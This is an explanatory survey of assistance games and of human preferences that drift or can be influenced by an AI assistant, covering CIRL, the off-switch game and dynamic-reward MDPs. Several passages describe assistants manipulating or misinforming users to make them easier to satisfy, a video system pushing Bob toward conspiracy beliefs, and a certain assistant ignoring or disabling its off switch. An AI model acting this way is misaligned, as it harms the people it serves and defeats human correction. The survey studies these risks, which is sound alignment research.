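# Changing and influenceable human rewards in assistance games

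## Assistance games and their assumption of a fixed reward

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant that share one payoff. The payoff is the person's reward, a numerical measure of how well things are going by that person's own standards. At the start only the person knows what the reward is, so the assistant has to work out what the person wants while already acting on it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard version of the model, usually called CIRL. In CIRL the person's preferences stay the same for the whole interaction.

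Real people's preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant can't follow both instructions, and her two messages don't settle which one it should follow. She may have thought it over and changed her mind, or she may have written the first message for exactly this situation.

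### From reward functions to a shared game

Most formal work on the subject starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of making decisions in sequence. An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and solving the MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward.

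People often write reward functions badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) avoids the need to write a reward function by inferring one that would explain a record of someone's behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal.

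IRL alone doesn't make a good assistant. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the reward function it infers will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the goal of getting the person what they want. A more fundamental problem is that IRL treats the person as acting alone while the robot watches, and the most efficient way to make coffee is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is kept, and let it try. CIRL allows for teaching by modeling the person and the robot as players in the same game.

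Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the players the human (H) and the robot (R). Here they are the person and the assistant. The game is a tuple, M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, with these parts:

- S is the set of world states, which both players observe.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the person and to the assistant.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability of the next state, given the present state and both players' actions.
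- Θ is the set of possible values of the reward parameter θ, which fixes how the person evaluates outcomes. Only the person observes θ.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward for a step. Both players receive it.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the distribution that supplies the first state and θ. Both players know this distribution.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Below 1, it makes later rewards count for less.

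The game begins with a single draw from P₀. At each step both players see the state and act, each sees what the other did, both receive the reward, and T produces the next state. The best pair of policies maximizes the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ). The person teaches and the assistant learns because both receive more reward when the assistant is better informed, although no rule requires them to do so.

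In a toy example of this inference, the person wants some mix of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and can make two items. Then the assistant makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each, and the game ends. Suppose the assistant starts with no idea of θ but knows that the person makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. After seeing the person make two staples, its belief is uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that its best policy is to act as though θ were equal to that mean. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each item are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the assistant makes 90 staples.

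Games with private information are very hard to solve in general, and the known algorithms for the broad class take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier to solve because only θ is private. The game can be recast as a problem for a single coordinator, who sees everything that both players see but doesn't see θ. At each step the coordinator tells the assistant what to do and gives the person a rule of the form "if your θ is this, do that". The coordinator's problem is a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision maker can't see the whole state and acts on a probability distribution over what it might be. Its |S| × |Θ| hidden states are the pairs (s, θ). For any pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward.

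It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and on the assistant's belief about θ. The whole history of the interaction collapses into that belief, b. When the person acts, Bayes's rule updates it:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(aᴴ | s, b, θ)

Each candidate value of θ gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted what the person just did.

The reduced problem is still hard to solve. The coordinator's rule for the person has to cover every value of θ, so the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the size of Θ. With five actions and ten candidate values, there are 5¹⁰ rules, nearly ten million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by using the fact that the person has full information. Their method also works for people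 who aren't perfectly rational, but it still assumes that θ is fixed.

### Where θ stands still

The static-reward assumption is visible in the notation. The state and actions have a time index, but θ does not. The transition function returns a new state but no new θ, so θ cannot change over time or in response to either player's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explicitly define Θ as a set of "static reward parameters" and contrast θ with the changing state of the world.

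The belief update depends on the same assumption. It multiplies evidence from the first step with evidence from the five-hundredth, which is valid only if both are evidence about the same θ. In the staples example, the θ that guided the person's actions in the first round is also used to score the assistant's output in the second.

Assuming a fixed reward gives every outcome one score, so there is a well-defined best pair of policies, except when several pairs tie and the players need some way to settle on the same one. It also means that if the person behaves differently under different values of θ, the assistant's belief can converge on the right value, provided that value is among the candidates. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that in a related model where a robot takes orders, the robot never stops making mistakes if its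 model of the person's preferences leaves out something the person cares about. A changing preference is a case of this kind, since Θ contains only fixed values.

The fixed reward also gives the two players the same goal. Economists study employers and employees who want different things, but in CIRL the only source of misalignment is that the assistant doesn't know θ. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the CIRL paper, describes some consequences in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Under certain assumptions about the assistant's prior, an assistant that solves the game never has negative value to the person. An assistant that is unsure of the person's preferences also has no incentive to stop the person from switching it off. Researchers have extended the basic game to imperfectly rational people, to people who don't know their own preferences, and to several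 people at once. Russell lists preferences that change over time as an open problem.

### Four things that can look like a change of preference

Alice's second message looks like a change of preference, but several different things could lie behind it.

Alice may have learned something about the world. If her doctor has told her that an alarming test result was a mistake, she still wants good health but has changed her beliefs about what it requires. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to call this a change in her reward function, and a modeller can represent her beliefs separately from θ. But if the score depends on what Alice believes, the assistant can raise it by misinforming her, so the designer has to decide whether to score outcomes by her actual beliefs or by correct ones.

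Alice may also just be hungry. Hunger, tiredness and anger temporarily change what people ask for. Someone who turns down breakfast because they have just eaten it still likes breakfast. CIRL can handle such cases by including hunger in the state s, since the reward already depends on s. But CIRL assumes the assistant can see s, and it can't see Alice's hunger.

A third possibility is that she has found out what she likes. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, calls this preference update. His example is the durian, a fruit that some people find sublime and others compare to sewage, and which he had deliberately never tried. On his account, there is already a fact about whether he would like it, which a bite would reveal but not change. Here θ is fixed, but the person doesn't fully know it. This violates a different assumption of CIRL, that the person observes θ from the outset. Hadfield-Menell's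 thesis includes a game that drops this assumption, in which the assistant helps someone choose among options whose payoffs the person is still discovering.

Finally, Alice may have come to care about different things, say, more about pleasure and less about a long life. Russell reserves the term preference change for this. His extreme examples of its causes are drugs and brain surgery, and it doesn't come from evidence about what one's preferences already were. Only this one of the four contradicts the static-reward assumption.

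An assistant that sees only requests and clicks will struggle to tell these apart. Reward-learning methods usually assume that people are well informed and nearly rational, and under that assumption an unskilled chess player seems to be losing on purpose. Carroll and colleagues respond by letting θ stand for the person's whole "cognitive state", including anything that affects how the person evaluates a step. Whether a change counts as a reward change then depends on what the best available learning method can separate out. If it can't separate out hunger, for example, Alice's reward function changes whenever she gets hungry.

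They accept that looseness because they doubt that anyone will find a "true reward function". That would require either a complete mathematical account of human bias or feedback from a person who is fully informed, impartial and calm. Their view is probably right for engineering purposes, but it isn't enough to decide which Alice to obey, since most people would treat a craving very differently from a considered change of heart.

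### Drift and influence

A real change in θ can have two sources. Drift is change that the assistant doesn't cause, such as when Alice gets older, makes new friends or grows bored of lentils. Influence is any difference the assistant makes to how her preferences develop, for good or ill. Telling them apart requires a baseline, and Carroll and colleagues use an assistant that does nothing at every step. They use the term "natural reward evolution" for how Alice's reward function would develop with that assistant. Since chance plays a part, this is a probability distribution over the courses her reward function could take.

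Judging influence against the baseline gives some results that ordinary speech would not. Suppose Alice would have given up her diet by spring, but the assistant's steady encouragement keeps her on it. The assistant has influenced her preferences even though they haven't changed. If she instead gives up the diet in spring, exactly as she would have without an assistant, her preferences have changed without any influence from the assistant. In Carroll and colleagues' continuation of the story, the assistant soothes Alice's worries about her health, and she ends up content with a routine of unhealthy food. Someone who saw only her orders could mistake this for drift.

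Under drift, θₜ₊₁ can differ from θₜ, so the assistant has to track a changing reward. Under influence, the change depends partly on the assistant's own policy, and an assistant that earns reward for satisfying people may gain by making them easier to satisfy. The dynamic-reward MDP models both cases with a transition function that returns a new θ along with the new state.

### Russell's own statement of the problem

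Russell raised most of these difficulties himself. *Human Compatible* proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which they must learn from human behaviour, and its ninth chapter discusses what happens when those preferences change. He begins with a case that his proposal handles well, the shift in moral standards over centuries. Few people today would want a machine to carry out the preferences of ancient Rome. His machines would adapt to such changes because they have to learn "the current preferences of current humans".

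Individual change worries Russell more, for two reasons. The first is that it isn't clear whether a decision should follow the preferences a person has when making it or the ones they will have during and after its consequences. Doctors face this problem because people's wishes about treatment and end-of-life care often change dramatically once they fall seriously ill. The second is that there seems to be no rational basis for choosing to change one's preferences. Someone who prefers A to B might be offered an experience that would make her prefer B. She would then choose B, which she doesn't now want, so it is hard to see why she would agree to the experience.

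He illustrates the conflict with Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens and ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore any later plea for release. Ulysses wanted them to respect his earlier preferences. If they had followed his current preferences when he begged for release, they would have untied him, so the rule that works for Roman morals fails here.

Russell also writes that an intelligent machine might deliberately modify people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He rejects a ban on altering preferences at all as "completely impossible", because a useful household robot would probably affect what its owners want merely by existing. As a possible solution, he suggests that machines learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about how their preferences may change. The later essay still lists the "plasticity of human preferences" as an open problem,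 which includes the philosophical question of how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change and the practical question of how to make sure that AI systems have no incentive to change them.

### Psychological evidence

How much people's preferences change is an empirical question, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys several decades of research on it. The paper argues that preferences are unstable, and it mostly reports the direction of effects rather than their size.

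The slow changes give the clearest case against a fixed θ. Adolescents are unusually sensitive to rewards and to the approval of their peers, while older adults put more weight on emotional balance and close relationships. Studies that follow people through adulthood also find systematic shifts in personality. An assistant that stays with the same person for twenty years has to account for these changes, unlike one that someone uses for an afternoon.

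Other changes take minutes. Hunger and sexual arousal alter people's patience and their attitude to risk. When two rewards are far off, people often plan to wait for the later one, then take the earlier one when it is close. Alice did something similar if her second message was a lapse. Reversals like hers are predictable enough that a model might treat them as temporary states and keep θ fixed.

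Choosing also affects preference. After people pick one of two options, they tend to rate the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower than before. Psychologists first explained this as a way to reduce the discomfort of giving something up. Later studies found the effect most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain, and traced part of it to learning and inference, so part of the effect may be what Russell calls update.

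Measuring preferences also affects them. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, and they express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price the options. Russell recounts an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people held a hand in water at 14 degrees Celsius for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds at 15 degrees. Most preferred to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. Kahneman's explanation is that people remember an experience mostly by its worst and last moments. This is evidence against a related assumption of CIRL, that the value of an experience is the sum of the values of its steps.

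Framing effects may occur because people report a stable θ badly, or because they have no settled θ until someone asks. Kanwal and Tran take the second view and treat every attempt to elicit a preference as an intervention in it. The experiments don't show which view is right, but the second would be a more serious problem for assistance games. The assistant in CIRL learns θ by watching the person choose, and may ask questions to learn faster. If choosing and answering help to form preferences, the assistant changes θ while measuring it.

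## What fails when preferences change on their own

The CIRL belief update gives a person's oldest choices as much weight as their most recent ones. If θ drifts, the old choices may reflect a preference the person no longer has, but the assistant's task is to track the current one.

### Ten healthy dinners

Suppose Alice prefers either healthy food or fast food, and the dinner she chooses each evening matches her preference with probability 0.8. The rest of the time she slips, perhaps because she is tired. The assistant starts at even odds. A healthy choice is four times as likely from someone who prefers healthy food as from someone who doesn't (0.8 against 0.2). An assistant that assumes a fixed θ therefore multiplies its odds by four after each healthy dinner and divides them by four after each fast-food dinner. In logarithms this is a running sum:

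Lₙ = Lₙ₋₁ + LLRₙ

Lₙ is the log of the odds that Alice prefers healthy food. LLRₙ, the log-likelihood ratio, is +log 4 for a healthy dinner and −log 4 for fast food. Ten healthy dinners in a row raise the odds to 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. If Alice then switches to fast food for good, the assistant needs ten fast-food dinners just to return to even odds.

Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the exact rule for two possibilities with a fixed chance H of switching at each step. It adds one operation. If p was the assistant's probability last night that Alice prefers healthy food, then tonight, before she orders, it is

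p′ = (1 − H)p + H(1 − p)

The assistant then applies the same factor of four as before. In log odds the whole rule is

Lₙ = ψ(Lₙ₋₁, H) + LLRₙ, where ψ(L, H) = L + log[(1−H)/H + e^(−L)] − log[(1−H)/H + e^L]

When H is 0, the two added terms cancel and the fixed-θ rule returns. When H is 0.5, ψ is always zero, so past evidence has no effect. In between, ψ shrinks a weak belief to about (1 − 2H)L and keeps a strong one below log[(1−H)/H]. With a 5% chance of change per dinner, the odds before each dinner can't exceed 19 to 1, no matter how long the record is.

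The table gives each assistant's probability that Alice prefers healthy food.

| Alice's dinners | Fixed θ | 5% chance of change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 healthy | 80% | 80% |
| 2 healthy | 94.1% | 93.1% |
| 4 healthy | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| 10 healthy | 99.9999% | 98.3% |
| then 1 fast food | 99.9996% | 78% |
| then 2 fast food | 99.998% | 43% |
| then 3 fast food | 99.994% | 16% |
| then 10 fast food | 50% | 1.7% |

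The assistant that allows for drift reverses its belief after two contrary dinners, whether it has seen a hundred healthy dinners or a thousand, because its confidence levels off early. The fixed-θ assistant adapts more slowly the longer it has observed Alice. Her slips before and after the change roughly balance out, so if her tastes change after n dinners, the assistant needs about n more on average to return to even odds. If they change after five years, she would have to wait about five more.

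An assistant that reacts quickly never becomes certain, even about someone who never changes. If Alice always prefers healthy food but slips and chooses fast food one time in five, she will slip twice in a row about four times in a hundred dinners. Each time, the assistant will wrongly conclude that she now probably prefers fast food, and her next healthy dinner will bring its belief back to 76% at most. The fixed-θ assistant would correctly ignore those slips. The trade-off is worst when each choice reveals little about her preference. If Alice's choices matched her preference 99% of the time, one contrary dinner would be strong evidence of a change, and there would be few false alarms.

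With more than two candidate preferences, the assistant needs a probability of moving from each θ to each other one. The CIRL belief update then becomes

b′(θ′) ∝ P(aᴴ | s, b, θ′) × Σ_θ P(θ′ | θ) b(θ)

The sum spreads the old belief over the values θ might have moved to, and the first factor then reweights each value by how well it fits what the person just did.

### Drift and the off-switch argument

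Uncertainty about θ also gives an assistant a reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed an assistant with three options. It can carry out an action worth U to the person, it can switch itself off, which is worth 0, or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the assistant off. The assistant doesn't know U. A rational person allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth the expected value of whichever is larger, U or 0. If the assistant decides alone, it has to choose before it knows. The argument rests on the inequality

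E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is strictly larger whenever U could be either positive or negative, so an assistant that is unsure what the person wants does better by leaving the off switch alone.

The gain from asking first depends on how uncertain the assistant is about whether the user would want the action. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example of Russell's in which an assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user. If the value of the booking is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking outright is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. As the assistant approaches certainty about the value, the gain from asking falls to zero.

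It falls below zero if the person sometimes errs. For a belief about U that is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[dπ/dU] − |μ| × P(C)

where π is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, given U, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is the assistant's uncertainty multiplied by how closely the person's decisions follow U. The second is what the assistant would expect to lose if the switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike. With no uncertainty only the loss remains, and the best policy is to ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. It is a mistake if the assistant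 is certain only because it has ruled out change. When U drifts between decisions, each movement adds fresh variance, so an assistant that allows for drift always has some of the first term left.

Suppose a dinner is worth +1 if it matches Alice's current preference and −1 if it doesn't. The assistant believes with probability p, above one half, that a healthy dinner would match, so ordering one without asking is worth 2p − 1. If it asks, Alice gives the right answer with probability q, so following her answer is worth 2q − 1. Asking is therefore better exactly when q > p, meaning Alice's answer is more reliable than the assistant's guess.

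If Alice always answers correctly, the fixed-θ assistant gains only about a millionth of a dinner by asking her after ten healthy dinners, so any inconvenience from interrupting her would outweigh the gain. The assistant that allows for drift is 93.5% sure of her preference before the eleventh dinner and gains 0.065 of a dinner by asking. If her answers are right 97% of the time, the fixed-θ assistant does better to stop asking after three healthy dinners. The assistant that allows for drift never does better to stop, because its confidence before a dinner can't exceed 95%, which is below the accuracy of her answers.

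If Alice's answers are only 80% reliable, like her ordinary choices, both assistants would take over the ordering after watching those ten dinners. The fixed-θ assistant gets no new evidence once it stops asking, so its belief stays the same and it orders healthy food indefinitely. The other assistant becomes less sure with every dinner it orders without asking. Its confidence falls from 93.5% to 89%, 85% and 82%. Before the fifth dinner it is 79%, which is below the reliability of Alice's answer, so the assistant asks again.

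Preference drift partly answers a common objection to the off-switch argument, that the assistant's uncertainty runs out once it has learned all it can from people's behaviour. Drift creates new uncertainty for as long as the person lives, but only about which of the assistant's candidate preferences the person holds now. If all the candidates are wrong, this uncertainty doesn't help. The assistant also has less need to ask Alice about her tastes if it could follow them from her grocery receipts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

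Setting H higher than the evidence warrants, to keep the assistant deferential, may make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the assistant produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian estimate. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced that value, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

Neth adds that the assistant may mishear the answer. In the second hotel case, confusing "yes" and "no" just over 1.2% of the time would cancel the gain from asking. In the first, where the assistant is much less sure, it could mishear 30% of answers and still do better by asking. Neth also argues that some assistants might not value information at all, such as those that are built to give special weight to worst cases or can't count on updating their beliefs correctly. Allowing for drift doesn't help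 with either problem.

### Estimating how fast people change

The assistant's estimate of H determines how quickly it responds. Glaze and colleagues tested whether people can learn such a rate from experience. In one task, people saw a star on a screen and judged which of two triangles had produced it, while the source switched at a rate that ranged from 5% to 95% between blocks of trials. People weren't told the rate and adapted to it imperfectly, but the rates implied by their judgments still correlated with the true ones at 0.72. In more than half of the sessions, however, the experimenters told them the right answers for part of each block, whereas an assistant rarely finds out what Alice preferred on a given night.

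A constant H is also a simplification. *PEARL* (2026), which presents a method for selectively forgetting outdated preferences, argues that endless drift at a constant rate is unrealistic and that people usually go through a period of rapid change and then settle. In its simulation, 75% of users change their ratings quickly over three rounds of training and then keep the new ones. Every method did worse during the change. By the tenth round, PEARL was 3.6 points ahead of a greedy method that always recommended its current best guess, because PEARL had tried things out during the change. This pattern seems plausible for someone discovering a new kind of music, but less so for the slow shifts in people's priorities over adult life.

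Another approach assumes that preferences stay constant between abrupt changes and tries to detect those changes directly. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) reviews several such methods. One, by Yu and colleagues, checks for shifts in the average reward across a window of recent steps. Its total loss grows at most in proportion to the number of changes multiplied by the logarithm of the time elapsed. The loss would therefore be much larger for a person whose preferences change every week than for one whose preferences change twice in ten years.

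Systems built on language models face a similar problem. Some learn from a record of past interactions in their input, without any change to the model itself. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, points out that after a reward switches, records of previously optimal behaviour can mislead these models, especially those trained to imitate histories that earned high rewards. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes keeping an explicit memory of the user's preferences and using feedback to add to it or revise it. The paper distinguishes a memory that is wrong because the agent never knew the preference from one that is wrong because the preference has changed.

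A system that tracks changing preferences can still lag behind them. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that writes personalized summaries of product reviews. In one test, a simulated reader's interest moved steadily from one aspect of a product to another. Two versions of the system followed the change late because they get feedback only after showing a summary. The version that picked its evidence partly at random recovered better, apparently because it was less likely to keep showing the aspects it had favoured early on. These tests use simulated preferences, so they show that a tracker can follow a known pattern of drift, but not how often real people's preferences drift that way.

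### People who are still learning what they like

In what Russell calls preference update, a person's choices change although θ doesn't. Someone arranging a new desk may try a different layout every day for a week. An assistant that assumes θ is drifting would discount the early choices as out of date. Those choices are still evidence about the same θ, but the assistant has to interpret them as experiments.

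*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this case. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options, called arms, whose average payoffs are unknown. Here, the person suggests an arm in each round, the assistant pulls that arm or another, and only the person sees the payoff. Success means low regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm.

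If the person already knows the best arm and only slips occasionally, the assistant can pull whichever arm the person has suggested most often. It will make only a limited number of mistakes on average, however long the game lasts. The same strategy can fail permanently if the person is still learning. Suppose one arm has a known reward and the other is better on average but unfamiliar. After an unlucky early result from the unfamiliar arm, the person starts suggesting the known one. If the assistant then pulls the known arm too, neither of them gets evidence that the unfamiliar arm is better. Chan and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability. The assistant can avoid it by trying every arm occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise following the person's most frequent suggestion. This works if the person most often suggests the arm that has given the best rewards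 so far.

Chan and colleagues then trained assistants for five kinds of simulated learner, each facing four arms for 50 rounds. One learner suggested the arm with the best record 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise. An assistant that modelled this correctly raised the total reward by 2.13, while one that assumed the learner already knew the best arm lowered it by 3.95. For four of the five kinds of learner, making that assumption was worse than giving no help.

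The best learners weren't always the easiest to help. A person who suggests the same arm again after a success and switches after a failure does badly alone, because even the best arm sometimes fails. But an assistant that understands this pattern can infer the last payoff exactly from the person's next suggestion, so in theory it can do as well as if it saw every payoff. In the experiments, this pair had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

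Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that watching someone learn can reveal more than watching an expert. In their simplest example, one action usually produces an apple and the other a banana. A beginner's first choice reveals nothing about which fruit they like. If they get an apple and then repeat the action, they probably like apples, and if they switch, they probably don't. This works even when both actions produce each fruit half the time. Neither action is better in that case, so an expert's choices would reveal nothing.

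The observer has to know that the person is learning. Giles and Chan also simulated people moving around a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, so a random guess would be right 4% of the time. After 181 demonstrations by a learner, an observer who assumed the learner was an expert gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. In most cases, an observer with a roughly correct model of how the person learned did much better. Mistaking an expert for a learner also made the inference worse, so an assistant can't avoid the problem by assuming that everyone is learning.

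### Online assistance games

Most of these methods try to follow θ through the person's choices. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, take a different route. In their online assistance game, the person's preference can be different in every round, and the person and the assistant learn a shared way of communicating it. The game has T rounds. Before it starts, nature fixes the whole sequence of preferences θ⁽¹⁾, …, θ⁽ᵀ⁾. In each round:

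1. The person sees θ⁽ᵗ⁾ and takes an action.
2. The assistant sees the action but not θ⁽ᵗ⁾, and responds with an action of its own.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which depends on the two actions and θ⁽ᵗ⁾.

The assistant also sees the reward, as if Alice rated every dinner, but it can't tell what a different response would have earned.

A policy for the person assigns an action to each preference, and a policy for the assistant assigns a response to each of the person's actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret. This compares the reward the two actually earn with the reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight:

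R = α × max over (π_H, π_A) of Σₜ r(π_H, π_A; θ⁽ᵗ⁾) − Σₜ r(π_H⁽ᵗ⁾, π_A⁽ᵗ⁾; θ⁽ᵗ⁾)

A fixed pair of policies can still handle a changing preference, because the person's action can signal the current θ each time. Once the two players have a good code for these signals, drift alone doesn't reduce their reward, and the regret measures the reward they lose while learning one. The factor α, between 0 and 1, lowers the benchmark to a fraction of the best possible reward.

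Their algorithms work with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. An assistant policy amounts to a menu with one response for each action the person can take, and the person picks the best item for the current preference. Adding an item to a long menu helps less than adding it to a short one. Efficient algorithms for building menus with this property guarantee only about 63% of the best possible value, which is where α comes from. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction with regret that stays manageable as the game grows, unless RP = NP, which would make a large class of apparently hard problems easy for randomized algorithms. Their proof uses the known hard problem of choosing k sets that together cover as many elements as possible. Here the elements are preferences, and each set contains the preferences that one response would satisfy.

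Without prior coordination, regret grows as about T^(3/4). If the players agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of the person's actions into assistant policies, the growth slows to about T^(1/2), which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. In both cases, the average shortfall per round against the 63% benchmark shrinks towards zero. Halving it takes about sixteen times as many rounds without the code and about four times as many with it.

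These guarantees assume that the person runs an algorithm that plans as if it controlled both players and rarely changes its policy. The assistant keeps a separate learner for each of the person's actions so that it can adapt when the policy does change. Real people don't run such algorithms, and they know their own preferences less reliably than the guarantees assume. The result shows that two well-designed players can achieve good assistance despite frequent drift, but it doesn't show that Alice and her assistant would.

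The guarantees also depend on nature fixing the preferences in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead let nature choose each preference after seeing how the earlier rounds went (Appendix B). The assistant earns 1 for naming the person's preference and 0 otherwise. With three preferences and only two signals, some fixed code would have been right at least two thirds of the time, because it could leave out whichever preference came up least. During play, though, the person and the assistant each choose their side of the code without knowing the other's current choice. In every round there is some preference that they have at most an even chance of communicating, and nature can pick it. However long they play, they therefore average at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 less per round than the best fixed code. With M signals and at least M + 1 preferences, the loss is at least (M − 1)/(2M + 2) per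 round, a bound that approaches one half as M grows.

This is a worst case, in which preferences change in whatever way defeats the players. Alice's tastes might respond to her assistant in a much less harmful way, and the theorem doesn't rule out good assistance then. But assistance regret is harder to interpret when preferences respond to the assistant, because it scores every alternative policy on the preferences that actually occurred, even though a different policy would have produced different ones.

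## A formal model of rewards that the assistant can change

If Alice's preferences depend on what her assistant does, a model that compares policies has to include the effect of each action on her preferences. Carroll and colleagues do this with the dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, in which θ can change at every step along with the state of the world. It is a tuple, M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, with these parts:

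- S is the set of world states.
- Θ is the set of reward parameters. Each one stands for a cognitive state that the person could be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the assistant.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of the next world state and the next reward parameter together, given the present ones and the assistant's action.
- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the reward for a step as judged by someone whose parameter is θ. There is one such function for every θ in Θ.

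The interaction lasts for H steps. If the assistant's actions do not affect how θ changes, all of the change is drift. Otherwise the assistant can influence the person. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which Θ has only one member.

CIRL also has a reward function for every θ, but these are competing hypotheses about one person, and at most one is correct. In a DR-MDP, the person can hold several of these reward functions, one after another. Each can also be used to evaluate any step, including steps at which the person holds a different one. People often make this kind of judgment. While sober, for example, someone may want their friends to take away their car keys when they are drunk, knowing that they will object at the time. In the model, this means using the sober reward function to evaluate a step at which the person is drunk.

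Carroll and colleagues include in Θ only the values that the person could reach under some policy. This leaves out the values of a perfectly informed or perfectly calm version of the person, though many people would like to know what such a version of themselves would think.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

The paper's main example is Bob, who uses an AI system that can show him conspiracy videos. The world state never changes, so only Bob's cognitive state matters. It is either "natural" or "influenced", and it starts out natural. Whatever his current state, Bob is always influenced at the next step if the system shows him a video and natural if it does nothing. His ratings are as follows.

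| | The system does nothing | The system shows a video |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's rating | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's rating | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob gives a video −100 even if, by the time he sees it, he would have become a conspiracy theorist and would enjoy it. Influenced Bob wants the videos even if he would have stopped believing them by then. Carroll and colleagues chose numbers that a reward-learning method might plausibly produce by asking Bob, in each cognitive state, to put a value on every possible step.

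A policy π is optimal with respect to θ if it maximizes

E_π[Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

Here θ has no time index, so the same reward function applies to every step, even though Bob's cognitive state may change several times during the interaction. Over three steps, natural Bob gives a total of 30 to a policy that never shows him a video and −300 to one that always does. Influenced Bob gives −300 to the first policy and 300 to the second. Each policy therefore gets the highest possible total under one reward function and the lowest possible under the other.

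A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ. Bob's case is ambiguous because the two versions of him disagree about which policy is best, though they might still agree about a great deal, such as that the app shouldn't crash. One reachable reward function that shares no optimal policy with the others is enough to make a problem ambiguous, even if the person has only a one-in-a-million chance of ever holding it, so most realistic problems are probably ambiguous.

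The designer has to add a criterion to the model to say which policy is best in an ambiguous case. Carroll and colleagues use a utility function U(ξ), where ξ is a trajectory, the complete record of world states, cognitive states and actions. A policy is optimal with respect to U if it maximizes the expected value of U(ξ). The designer could choose a U that evaluates every step by the preferences Bob has at the start, at the time of that step or at the end, or by some mixture of these. The choice of U also determines which changes to Bob are worth making.

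### Putting θ into the state

Someone familiar with MDPs might object that none of this is necessary. The state of an MDP is supposed to contain everything that affects the reward, so a modeller could add Alice's hunger and Bob's cognitive state to it. A single fixed reward function would then cover both versions of Bob, and the standard theory would supply an optimal policy.

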